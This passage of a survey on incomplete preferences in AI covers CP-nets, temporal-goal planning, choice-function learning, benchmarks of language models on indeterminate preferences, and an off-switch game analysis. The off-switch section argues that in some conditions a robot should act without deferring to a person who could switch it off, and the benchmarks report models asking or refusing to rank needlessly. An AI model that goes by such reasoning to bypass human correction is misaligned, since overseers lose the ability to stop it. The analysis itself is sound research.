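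Researchers had mostly justified this policy by its practical benefits, such as encouraging exploration. Pitis's paper, from July 2026, derives it from axioms. The difficulty is that many of these programs also give the agent a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, a random choice is worth only the average of its possible results, which leaves no room for a bonus. Pitis therefore applies independence only to chance events in the environment, and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices:

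1. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values.
2. The probability of an action depends only on how much the menu would lose in value without it.
3. Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the menu worse.

With at least three actions, the first and third axioms imply the Boltzmann formula. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c. Adding differences in value therefore multiplies the odds, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. The second axiom then fixes the value of a menu as (1/β) ln Σ exp(βq(b)). This equals the average value of the agent's choice plus a bonus proportional to the choice's entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

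The second axiom is hard to accept when options resemble one another. Suppose β is 1 and the courier values each route at the sum of its scores, so A and B are each worth 12, and A-minus and C are each worth 10. The courier takes A and B 44 per cent of the time each, and the menu is worth 12.82. Adding the parallel street with the same scores as A raises the menu's value to 13.18, although the street offers nothing new. The courier now takes either A or the parallel street 61 per cent of the time.

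Pitis gives a similar example, in which a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good. The model gives one of the paraphrases 91 per cent of the time. The suggested remedy is to group similar actions, choose a group and then choose an action within it.

Pitis also acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable in itself, and that they don't determine β. The agent's actual reward never falls as β rises, so a designer who cares only about reward and already knows the actions' values has no reason to want the randomness. The axioms also allow formulas other than the Boltzmann formula when there are only two actions, as is usual when people compare a language model's responses.

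The formula has a more basic problem for an agent with incomplete preferences, because it requires a number for every action and gives every action some chance of being chosen. The courier would take A-minus about 6 per cent of the time even when A is available. A designer could prevent this by removing dominated routes before the robot randomises, but that would break Luce's condition, because the odds between A-minus and B would depend on whether A is available. The courier would sometimes take A-minus when B is the only alternative, but never when A is also available.

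## Planning with partial orders and choosing at execution time

A plan with 20 features that can each turn out in two ways has more than a million possible outcomes, so nobody could compare them all pair by pair for a robot. People can instead state a few general preferences and let the robot work out what these imply. The robot can also leave some choices open until it carries out the plan, when it has more information about its situation and perhaps its user.

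### Conditional preferences

One language for such statements is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which AI researchers introduced in 1999. For each feature, the user names the other features that affect her preference about it, then ranks its values for each combination of those features' values. Each ranking applies only when all other features are the same. If she prefers a black jacket to a white one, she prefers any outfit with the black jacket to the same outfit with the white one, but not necessarily to an outfit that also has a different shirt.

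Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, give an example with three features:

| Feature | Preference |
|---|---|
| Jacket | Black over white |
| Trousers | Black over white |
| Shirt, if jacket and trousers match | Red over white |
| Shirt, if they differ | White over red |

To find the best outfit, the robot gives each feature its preferred value after setting the features it depends on. It picks the black jacket, then the black trousers and then, because these match, the red shirt. This forward sweep takes one step per feature. Applying the same steps to any other outfit never makes it worse and always ends with this one, so this outfit is optimal even though the ranking of all eight outfits is incomplete. If the black jacket is at the cleaner's, the robot starts with the white one and chooses the rest in the same way, which gives black trousers and a white shirt.

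The sweep requires an acyclic network, in which no feature depends on itself through a chain of others. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and also wants meat with red wine and fish with white. The wine depends on the food and the food on the wine, so the sweep has no feature it can set first. These preferences are still consistent, with two maximal meals, meat with red and fish with white, that the network does not rank against each other. Some other cyclic networks are inconsistent, which acyclic networks never are. An example is someone who wants the tie to match the shirt and the shirt to differ from the tie.

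### Why comparing two outcomes is harder than finding the best one

To show that one outfit is better than another, the robot has to find a series of improving flips, each of which changes one feature to a value the user prefers given the other features. If an outfit has a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, changing the jacket to black is an improving flip, so the outfit with the black jacket is better. The outfit with the white jacket violates only the preference about jackets, and the one with the black jacket violates only the preference about shirts. The user never said that jackets matter more than shirts, but "other things equal" implies it here because the preference about shirts depends on the jacket. A CP-net will give wrong answers for a user who doesn't intend this priority.

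No series of improving flips leads from a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt to a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt, or the other way, because both directions require swapping a black garment for a white one, which is never an improvement. The two outfits are therefore incomparable, even though the first violates two preferences and the second only one. Boutilier and colleagues treat incomparability as missing information, since some complete rankings that fit the user's statements rank the first outfit higher and others the second.

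The robot can check every path when there are three features, but with many features the search can be very long, because a path may have to change the same feature back and forth. For instance, one path to the best outfit changes the shirt from red to white after a new jacket creates a mismatch, and back to red after new trousers remove it. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) states that comparing outcomes is NP-complete for acyclic networks with two-valued features and at most one directed path between any two features, so no known method is fast in every case. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof treats each preference statement as an action in a planning problem, with the statement's condition as the action's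 precondition. Finding a series of improving flips then amounts to finding a plan.

A robot that needs only one acceptable option can avoid most of this work. Suppose the black jacket and black trousers cannot be worn together, which rules out the sweep's answer. The robot can rank the remaining outfits by jacket first, then by trousers, and finally by the shirt that suits them. Boutilier and colleagues show that such a ranking agrees with every statement in an acyclic network, so no available outfit is preferred to the one ranked first. In this example, the first is the black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt. But the user gave no reason to rank jackets above trousers, and a robot that takes only the first outfit would miss the other maximal one, the white jacket with black trousers and a white shirt. Showing the user all the maximal options can require the hard comparisons.

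### Goals that unfold over time

A CP-net ranks final outcomes, but a user may also care about the order in which things happen. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, imagine a gardener called Bob whose robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips don't live as long as the others, so Bob distinguishes four results:

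- p1: tulips first, then at least one other type
- p2: two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- p3: tulips only
- p4: only daisies, only orchids or nothing

He prefers p1 to p2 and p3, and both of these to p4, but does not rank p2 against p3. The bee's battery lasts 12 steps. It cannot pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a wandering bird enters its cell. Its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, therefore cannot guarantee a result and only gives each one some probability.

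The planner works in four steps:

1. It represents Bob's preferences as an automaton, which changes state whenever the bee pollinates a new type of flower. Six states are enough for this garden. Each belongs to one of the four results, and a graph records which results Bob prefers to which.
2. It combines the automaton with a Markov decision process that describes the garden, the bird and the weather. The combined state tells the bee where it is and what it has already pollinated.
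3. It compares policies by stochastic dominance, using for each result the chance of getting that result or one Bob likes at least as much.
4. It makes each of these chances an objective. In the garden, the objectives are the probability of p1, of p1 or p2, and of p1 or p3.

The last step turns the problem into a multi-objective decision process, for which solvers already exist. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy of this process is also nondominated in the original problem. The converse also holds, because the objectives are exactly the probabilities that the third step compares, so a policy that improves one of them without worsening another is better in both problems.

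In the 2022 version, the user has to supply the automaton. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) lets the user rank formulas in a temporal logic instead, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The program builds a small automaton for each formula and tracks them in parallel. When a run satisfies several formulas, only the most preferred ones count. If visiting A ranks above visiting B, a robot that visits both does no better than one that visits only A.

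This method can give an odd result when a run satisfies two incomparable goals. One run counts as at least as good as another if each of its top goals is at least as good as some top goal of the other. Suppose a courier's designer lists "deliver parcel X" and "deliver parcel Y" without ranking them. A run that delivers only X counts as strictly better than a run that delivers both, because Y is not at least as good as X. The designer can prevent this by adding "deliver both" as a third goal above the other two. The problem doesn't arise in the garden, where every run satisfies exactly one of Bob's four formulas.

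### Three ways to compare policies

The 2024 version also adds two other ways of comparing policies. Rahmani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ranking that has the same shape as Bob's. In terms of the garden, two of their probability distributions are:

| Result | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0% | 30% |
| p2 | 50% | 20% |
| p3 | 30% | 0% |
| p4 | 20% | 50% |

The original test, called the weak order, ranks Q above P because Q has a higher chance of p1, and the two policies have the same chance of p1 or p2 and the same chance of p1 or p3. A second test, the weak* order, replaces the chance of p1 with the chance of avoiding p4, and ranks P above Q. The strong order uses all four chances and leaves the two policies unranked.

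The strong order is the only one of the three that assumes nothing beyond the preferences Bob has stated. If p4 is worth 0 to him, the expected value of Q exceeds that of P by 0.3 × (value of p1 − combined value of p2 and p3). The weak order favours Q because it in effect assumes that p1 is worth at least as much as p2 and p3 together, and the weak* order assumes that it is worth at most as much, but Bob has said neither. The drawback of the strong order is that it can need nearly 2ⁿ objectives for n results that the user cannot rank, while the other two need at most one objective per result.

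With the weak order, the planner's model of the garden has 10,460 states, or 36,649 once combined with the automaton. Building both took about five seconds in 2024, compared with more than seven minutes for the 2022 program on a slower computer. To find policies, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed the best policy for each. These are three of them:

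| Policy | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly two types | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Mixed | 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Mostly tulips | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

No weights raised the chance of p1 above about 24 per cent, because the bee needs all 12 steps to achieve it and any delay makes it fail. Policies that aim for p1 also tend to produce p3, because a bee that fails to achieve p1 has often achieved p3 along the way.

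Equal weights gave a 70 per cent chance of p3 and a 5 per cent chance of p2 when the bee always moved where it intended. When it reached the intended cell only 70 per cent of the time, the same weights gave 12 per cent for p3 and 82 per cent for p2. Bob doesn't rank p2 against p3, so neither result is a mistake. But a planner that returned only the equal-weights policy would have chosen between them for him, and its choice would have depended on how reliably the bee reached its intended cell.

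### Returning several policies

The alternative is to give Bob a set of policies and let him choose. Much of multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to pursue several goals, takes this approach. Before the agent knows how its user will weigh the objectives, it learns a policy for every weighting that might matter and discards those that no weighting would select. Bob can then choose with a little arithmetic, and the bee does not have to plan again. Suppose he later decides that p1 is worth 10 to him and p4 nothing. If p2 is worth 6 and p3 is worth 3, the first policy in the table has the highest expected value of the three. If p2 is worth only 4 and p3 is still worth 3, the mixed policy is best. If p2 is worth 3 and p3 is worth 6, the last policy is best.

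A set based on weighted sums leaves out the courier's compromise route C. This loses nothing on average if the robot can toss a coin between A and B before each trip. But a client who wants every delivery to be moderately fast and moderately safe has reason to prefer C to a coin toss between extremes, and the planner should then keep C in the set.

Computing every Pareto-optimal policy is usually infeasible, so Rahmani and colleagues sampled weights. The set can also be too large to use. Few gardeners would read 1,000 policies, so someone still has to decide which ones to show them.

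### Preference for flexibility

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave a formal account of why an agent might value a menu for more than its best option. In his theory, the agent ranks menus instead of options, and the ranking meets three conditions. It is complete and transitive. A menu ranks at least as high as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding some options to a menu gains nothing, adding them to any larger menu that contains the first one also gains nothing.

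Kreps proved that, with finitely many options, an agent meets these conditions if and only if it values each menu S at

V(S) = Σₛ max uₛ(x),

where the maximum is over the options x in S and the sum is over a set of possible future tastes, each with its own utility function uₛ. The agent acts as if it will learn its taste before it has to choose from the menu.

The courier that learns just before leaving whether its parcel is urgent, so that only speed matters, or fragile, so that only safety does, fits this description. If the two are equally likely, its menus have these average values:

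| Menu | Urgent | Fragile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Keeping C open is worth 1 to a courier that otherwise has only A, and 0 to one that already has A and B. A planner can use the same calculation to decide which policies to store.

Kreps's agent can rank any two menus, and it values flexibility because it expects to learn something. If Bob will never be able to rank p2 against p3, waiting won't help him, and he might as well let the bee pick. Kreps's second condition also ignores the effort of choosing, which matters when a menu has 1,000 policies.

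### Selecting plans at run time

A belief-desire-intention agent chooses from a library of plans written by a programmer instead of computing a policy. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, the conditions in which it applies, and a series of steps, some of which may be further goals. When the agent takes on a goal, it checks which of the relevant plans apply given its current beliefs, and starts one of them. It chooses plans for later subgoals only when it reaches them, and if a plan fails, it can try another.

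Suppose a courier has plans to deliver a parcel by the bridge, by the ferry and by the coast road. If the bridge closes while the courier is loading, its menu shrinks to the other two plans, and it can continue without replanning. In many of these systems, the agent takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. That order works as a complete ranking, but the programmer's reasons for it aren't recorded, and the user cannot easily change it.

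Simeon Visser and colleagues let the user state preferences about how the agent achieves its goals and what resources it uses. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a holiday might prefer to travel by train and to spend little money. The agent has to choose a general plan before it has chosen the detailed plans below it, which determine what resources it will use. Visser and colleagues therefore summarise the detailed plans and pass the summaries up to the goals and plans above them, so that the agent can compare its options at each stage. Collecting the summaries takes one pass through the hierarchy, which requires much less computation than simulating every possible execution, but the summaries are less precise. If the ferry plan uses between 2 and 9 units of battery, depending on later choices, and the coast road always uses 5, the courier can't tell from the summary which plan will use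 less.

Reasoning about preferences during execution slows an agent that should react quickly, so Mostafa Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues moved this reasoning to before the agent runs. In their 2020 method, a program generates the possible outcomes of each plan in different situations and selects representative ones. It then sorts the plans using the user's preferences, expressed as a CP-net. The finished agent takes the first applicable plan, so preferences add nothing to its reaction time. The method adds work to the preparation, because the number of situations can double with each new condition and the program has to sort the plans again when the user's preferences change. The sorted list also puts incomparable plans in some order, so an observer of the finished agent could not tell which parts of the order came from the user.

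In 2022, the same group used CP-nets during execution for a narrower task. An agent can adopt a goal without all its details, such as delivering a parcel to some neighbour, and use the CP-net to fill in the rest when it needs to. Completing a partly specified outcome is one of the easy operations on a CP-net, because it takes only a forward sweep through the network. Boutilier and colleagues describe a similar use in software that displays medical records. The physician's CP-net specifies how to show each scan and note depending on what else is on the screen. When a reader opens a scan, the program holds that choice fixed and sweeps through the other items again.

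### Whether language models notice gaps

An agent built on a language model often gets its user's preferences as text and has to decide whether they settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the models structured lists of preferences and pairs of similar questions, one that the lists answered and one that they left open. A reply to an open question counted as correct only if it said that the answer could not be determined.

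In one task, models received a person's ranking of 50 items and had to state which of two bundles the person preferred. If one bundle has the first and fourth items and the other has the second and third, the ranking doesn't determine which is preferred. The models were almost always right when one bundle was at least as good item by item, but when neither was, they recognised this at most 20 per cent of the time, whichever type of ranking they received. They nearly always chose the bundle with the best item, even when the other had more than 20 items, and few mentioned that they were assuming the person would prefer it. Letting the models write code did not help, because they wrote the same assumption into the program.

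In another task, the models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to answer whether one item was preferred to another. For some pairs, a chain of about nine comparisons gave the answer, and for others no chain existed. The table shows the share of correct answers, first with an open question and then with a multiple-choice question that included "not enough information":

| Model | Chain exists, open | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, open | No chain, multiple choice |
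|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B called nearly everything incomparable, mostly because they stopped searching too early, which makes them look good at recognising incomparable items. Both found the answer every time when three comparisons were enough. On open questions, Claude always picked a winner, usually by counting how many other items each one beat, but the multiple-choice format made it too cautious. Only Gemini, with the extra option, got both answerable and unanswerable questions right. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked these models quite differently.

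The same trade-off appeared when the models had to match two groups of 30 so that no two people who weren't matched to each other would both be at least as happy together as with their assigned partners. Such a matching doesn't always exist. When told that it could return an empty answer, GPT-5.2 correctly did so in 97 per cent of the cases where no such matching existed, but it failed to return a valid matching in 93 per cent of the cases where one did.

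### Asking, relaxing or acting

An agent doesn't need to fill every gap it notices in a client's preferences. If the client's weight on speed is known to lie between 0.6 and 0.9, route A has the highest weighted sum whatever the exact weight, so the courier can take A without asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. The agent finds the acceptable actions under each possible completion of the client's preferences. If some action is acceptable under all the completions, the agent should take it. If each completion has an acceptable action but they have none in common, the agent should ask the question that decides between the completions. If the request is impossible whatever the client prefers, as when no flat meets both her budget and her limit on commuting, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints, because questions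 about preferences can't help.

This test for acting is much stricter than maximality or E-admissibility, since an E-admissible option needs to come first under only one completion. It is also the natural test when the client has a complete ranking and the agent can ask about it.

Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching partners. Each task left one thing uncertain: a preference, a group's objective, or whether the constraints could be satisfied. The tasks came in pairs that shared a source of uncertainty, but the agent should act in one and ask or relax the constraints in the other. A model that always asked when something was missing would therefore fail half the tasks about preferences. Exact solvers determined the right answers.

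GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response in 92.6 per cent of tasks, and did so for both tasks in 85.6 per cent of pairs. It made 321 errors, 303 of them in tasks where it should simply have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks. Both models were good at detecting that something was missing, but less good at recognising when it was irrelevant to the task.

A response also had to contain a usable action, question or repair. Astra met this stricter standard in only about half of the tasks, but much of the shortfall came from unclear instructions. It correctly decided to relax a constraint in all 720 tasks that called for it, and failed every one because it left out a field that the checker required. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues therefore compared the original prompts with prompts that specified the format exactly, and with prompts that also asked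 for evidence, such as the best action under each completion:

| Model | Measure | Original | Exact format | Format and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Right type of response | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| | Fully correct | 50.8% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Right type of response | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| | Fully correct | 32.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right type of response | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
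| | Fully correct | 50.8% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The exact format accounts for most of the gain in fully correct answers, but the models' decisions also improved. Evidence probably helped further because a model that writes down the best action for each completion can check whether those actions are the same. A designer can ask any agent that acts for a client to write this list. Reminding the models that they might or might not need to intervene helped much less.

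The models in the first study seem too ready to answer, while those in the second seem too ready to ask. The second study's models are mostly newer, but the difference in prompts may matter more. Hosseini and colleagues' open questions gave no hint that an answer might be missing, while Li and colleagues listed asking and relaxing among the possible responses. The multiple-choice results in the first study show how strongly such a list can push a model towards caution.

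In both sets of tasks, a gap also represents missing information. In Li and colleagues' preference tasks, exactly one comparison is hidden, so there are two completions and the client knows which is right. A client who has no ranking of two flats cannot answer the question the agent must ask under the rule. If she says she doesn't know, asking again won't help, so the agent must either use another rule to pick one of the maximal flats or leave the choice to her.

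## Learning several utilities and choice functions from observed choices

An agent that acts for a client may have only a record of her choices to learn from. Each entry lists the options on a menu and which of them she kept, and the agent has to infer a choice function that predicts what she will keep from new menus. The designer describes each option by its features, such as a route's length and traffic, so that the agent can apply what it learns about one route to similar ones.

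A single utility function is poorly suited to this task. If a program keeps the two options with the highest utility, it cannot vary the number it keeps from menu to menu. If it instead keeps every option above a fixed threshold, whether it keeps an option does not depend on what else is on the menu, so it cannot reproduce the courier's rule, which drops A-minus only when A is available.

### Pareto embeddings

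Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, propose learning several utilities at once and predicting that the client keeps the Pareto-undominated options. A neural network computes the utilities from each option's features. Training adjusts the network to reduce two penalties:

- For each kept option, the penalty grows as another option comes closer to beating it on every utility.
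- For each rejected option, the penalty measures how far its nearest rival is from beating it by a full point on every utility.

Suppose the client kept A, B and C and rejected A-minus. If the network has learned the original speed and safety scores, both penalties are zero, because A beats A-minus by one point on each score. If the network instead gives A-minus scores of 8 and 4, no option beats it. A comes closest but would need two more points on the second utility to win by a full point, so the penalty is 2. Training would then lower A-minus's second utility or raise A's. Two further terms keep options with similar features close together and stop the utilities from moving far from zero.

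Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the method on 14 simulated problems with 40,960 menus each. They scored the network by averaging the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that it identified correctly. Random selection scores 50 per cent on this measure. The network scored above 50 per cent on every problem and above 90 per cent on five. It always used two utilities, even for problems with five objectives.

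### A Gaussian-process model

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to have similar values. This gives a range of plausible utilities for each option, which narrows as more choices are recorded.

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices given some utilities. It is high when no kept option beats another kept option on every utility and, for each rejected option, at least one kept option beats it on every utility. The model allows for mistakes, which are more likely when utilities are close. The client never has to say which kept option beats a rejected one. This makes the questions easy to answer but large menus harder to learn from, because any of several kept options could be the reason for a rejection.

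With enough utilities, the model could fit any record consistent with a quasi-ordering, so the number of utilities must be limited. Benavoli and colleagues start with one utility and keep adding more while this improves the model's predictions of the choices from each menu based on the other menus. In a simulation with two true utilities and 50 menus of three options, the prediction score was −882 with one utility, −34 with two and −42 with three, where higher is better. The score with one utility is so low because a single utility can never account for the client keeping two options.

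Benavoli and colleagues compared the model with the neural network on ten simulated problems, and the model performed better. They then took five datasets with three measured outputs each, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts, and used the outputs as utilities to generate choices from pairs. The rival methods cannot learn from a choice that keeps both options, so Benavoli and colleagues supplied a winner for each such pair, either the option that was better on two of the three outputs or one picked by coin toss.

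| Dataset | Model with several utilities | Best rival, majority winner | Best rival, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive manufacturing | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The numbers are shares of correct predictions on new pairs. The selection procedure also found the right number of utilities, three, on all five datasets. But a computer generated these choices using the rule the model assumes, so the results don't show that people choose this way. A client who keeps only the fastest and the safest route would not fit the model, because pairwise comparisons cannot reproduce her choices. The model would have to treat her rejection of C from the full menu as a mistake.

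If the client makes no mistakes, her choices reveal only how each utility orders the options, so software shouldn't add the learned utilities together or average them over lotteries without asking her more questions.

### Comparing whole trips

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of a robot's recorded trips, and a program infers a reward from the answers and trains the robot on it. If the person can't decide, developers commonly discard the pair. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) keep these pairs and accept "incomparable" as an answer, alongside "first better", "second better" and "equally good".

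In this model, a trip is more likely to be preferred when the sum of its advantages over the other trip is larger, and "incomparable" is more likely when those advantages vary more across the objectives. A's advantages over B are 6 in speed and −6 in safety. These sum to zero but differ widely, so "incomparable" is the most likely answer. A's advantage over A-minus is 1 in both objectives, so there is no variation to make "incomparable" more likely.

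Drago and colleagues prove that training becomes harder with two or more objectives. No model that gives the sensible answer in clear cases has a convex loss function, so training can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Suppose a model compares two trips by speed and safety. It should rate "incomparable" as likely when the first trip is much faster and the second much safer, or the reverse, and as unlikely halfway between these cases, where the trips are equally good. The loss for the answer "incomparable" must then be low at both ends and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

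Even unlimited comparisons may not identify the objectives. With two objectives, the answers determine everything about them except which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives usually produce the same answers. The answers always determine the sum of the objectives, so the robot can still find the best policy for someone who weights them equally. These results assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are and which features they depend on.

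### What a refusal to choose can mean

If the client keeps both A and B, she may find them incomparable. She may instead have a single utility but be unable to notice the difference between them, as in the threshold models of bounded choice. Or she may lack information, such as whether tomorrow's parcel is fragile. Benavoli and colleagues use several utilities to represent both conflicting criteria and missing information, while Drago and colleagues distinguish the two and study only conflicting criteria.

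The record may not show which explanation is right. If the client can't taste a difference of a few grains of sugar, a program that models her refusals with a second utility will infer a conflict that doesn't exist. If she was waiting for information, the program will treat a temporary gap as permanent.

The program can learn more by supplying the missing fact and asking again. To test for a threshold, it can add slightly worse versions of both routes, A-minus and B-minus, because no single utility with a fixed threshold fits the courier's ranking of all four.

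### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

In most datasets of human preferences, people cannot decline to choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon prove that a person with two utilities who must always pick one option can look to an observer like someone with a single utility who makes random errors. They assume that she settles each conflict between her utilities with a weighted sum, and that her weight varies a little from one choice to the next.

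Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be x's advantages over y on the two utilities, t the average weight on the first utility, and τ the standard deviation of that weight. If the variation is small, the probability that she picks x is approximately

Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is x's advantage in average utility, and the denominator acts as the noise.

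Suppose her weight on speed averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She prefers A to B whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the average, so she picks A about 84 per cent of the time.

| Pair | Advantage of the first in average utility | Apparent noise | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A-minus | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| A and B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 84% |
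| A and C | 1.6 | 0.6 | Over 99% |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 75% |

A's advantage over B is larger than its advantage over A-minus, yet she picks A over B less reliably than she picks A over A-minus. Noise of constant size would produce the opposite pattern. An observer who checks how errors vary between pairs can find signs of a second utility, but a program that assumes constant noise will miss them.

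Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that the usual way of aligning language models is flawed from the start, because annotators must always choose. Their lemma supports a more limited criticism. In this example, the forced answers give the correct average weight, 0.6, but don't show that the person had no settled weight. A program trained on them will therefore recommend A over B with more confidence than she has.

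When no single score fits the answers, the fitted score can also depend on which questions the developer asked. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry score finds the closest available match to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In the earlier cycle, x usually beats y, y usually beats z and z usually beats x. A developer who never compares x with z gets the ranking x, y, z. Omitting the comparison of x with y instead gives y, z, x, and omitting that of y with z gives z, x, y.

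### When a robot should defer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use their lemma to study an assistance game based on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot has learned about a person's utility from her stated preferences and proposes an action. It can take the action, wait (which leaves things as they are) or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is her utility.

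Suppose the robot thinks a new route is equally likely to gain its user 10 or lose her 6. Acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 0. Deferring to her is worth 5 if she never makes mistakes, because she accepts the gain and blocks the loss. If she decides wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth 3.4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is certain that the route gains exactly 2, deferring to her with that error rate is worth only 1.6, because she can't improve on acting and wrongly blocks the route one time in five.

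This reasoning holds generally when she has one utility. An uncertain robot should always defer to a person who makes no mistakes, and a certain robot loses nothing by doing so. If she makes mistakes, a certain robot should never defer (unless the options are equally good), and an uncertain one should defer only if the benefit of her knowledge outweighs the harm from her mistakes. A robot that relies on a single best estimate of her utility treats that estimate as certain, so it will not defer even if the estimate is wrong.

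Forced comparisons can therefore make a robot stop deferring to a rational person. Her changing weights look like mistakes to a robot that is certain of her average utility, so it expects her to get some decisions wrong and overrides her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon suggest letting her say that options are incomparable and giving the robot one payoff for each of her utilities. If the robot defers, she accepts its proposal only if it is better on every utility, and otherwise keeps things as they are. Deferring is then undominated for a robot that knows her utilities.

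The same does not hold in general for an uncertain robot, although they state that it does. Suppose a new route independently changes speed and safety, each by +2 with probability 0.8 and by −1 with probability 0.2. Acting gains 1.4 on average in each. If the robot defers, she accepts only when both improve, which has probability 0.64, so the average gain is 1.28 in each. Acting therefore dominates deferring. This can also happen with the normally distributed utilities in their model. If the two gains are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, acting gains 1 on average in each utility and deferring gains about 0.91.

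The reason is the one that makes a coin toss between A and B better than C on average. She turns down a route that is faster but less safe and one that is safer but slower, although an even chance of the two is an improvement in both respects. These are the corrected results:

| The person | Certain robot | Uncertain robot |
|---|---|---|
| One utility, no mistakes | Deferring ties for best | Deferring is always optimal |
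| One utility, some mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | It depends |
| Two utilities, forced to choose | Deferring is never optimal | It depends |
| Two utilities, may call options incomparable | Deferring is undominated | Deferring is never worse than waiting, but acting can dominate it |

The last two rows assume that she makes no mistakes other than the apparent ones that arise when she is forced to choose. If she does make other mistakes, a robot that is certain should not defer to her, even when she can say that options are incomparable.

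Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also ran 1,000 simulations of the game with one utility. In each, the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it used a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, it never deferred. Its decisions were similar across three methods that track uncertainty, although two of them were only rough approximations. The simulations illustrate the theorem for one utility but don't test the results about forced choices or incomparability.

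The single-utility results also assume that the robot has no aim except the person's utility, that asking her does not lower utility, and that the two agree about the world. If asking does lower utility, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, and an uncertain robot in the first example should act without asking when the loss exceeds 3. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the robot's and the person's beliefs differ, because the robot may expect her to block a good proposal for what it considers a bad reason.

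### Do language models have one ranking?

Researchers can apply the same methods to language models' choices. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted a single noisy utility to models' pairwise choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether several rankings fit better.

Seven open-weight models compared items from four sets of 50. They had to say which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair in a set repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and had to pick one item each time.

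If each item has one fixed score and the noise is independent and of the same kind for every item, choices satisfy a strong form of transitivity. When a model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule in the car dilemmas. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

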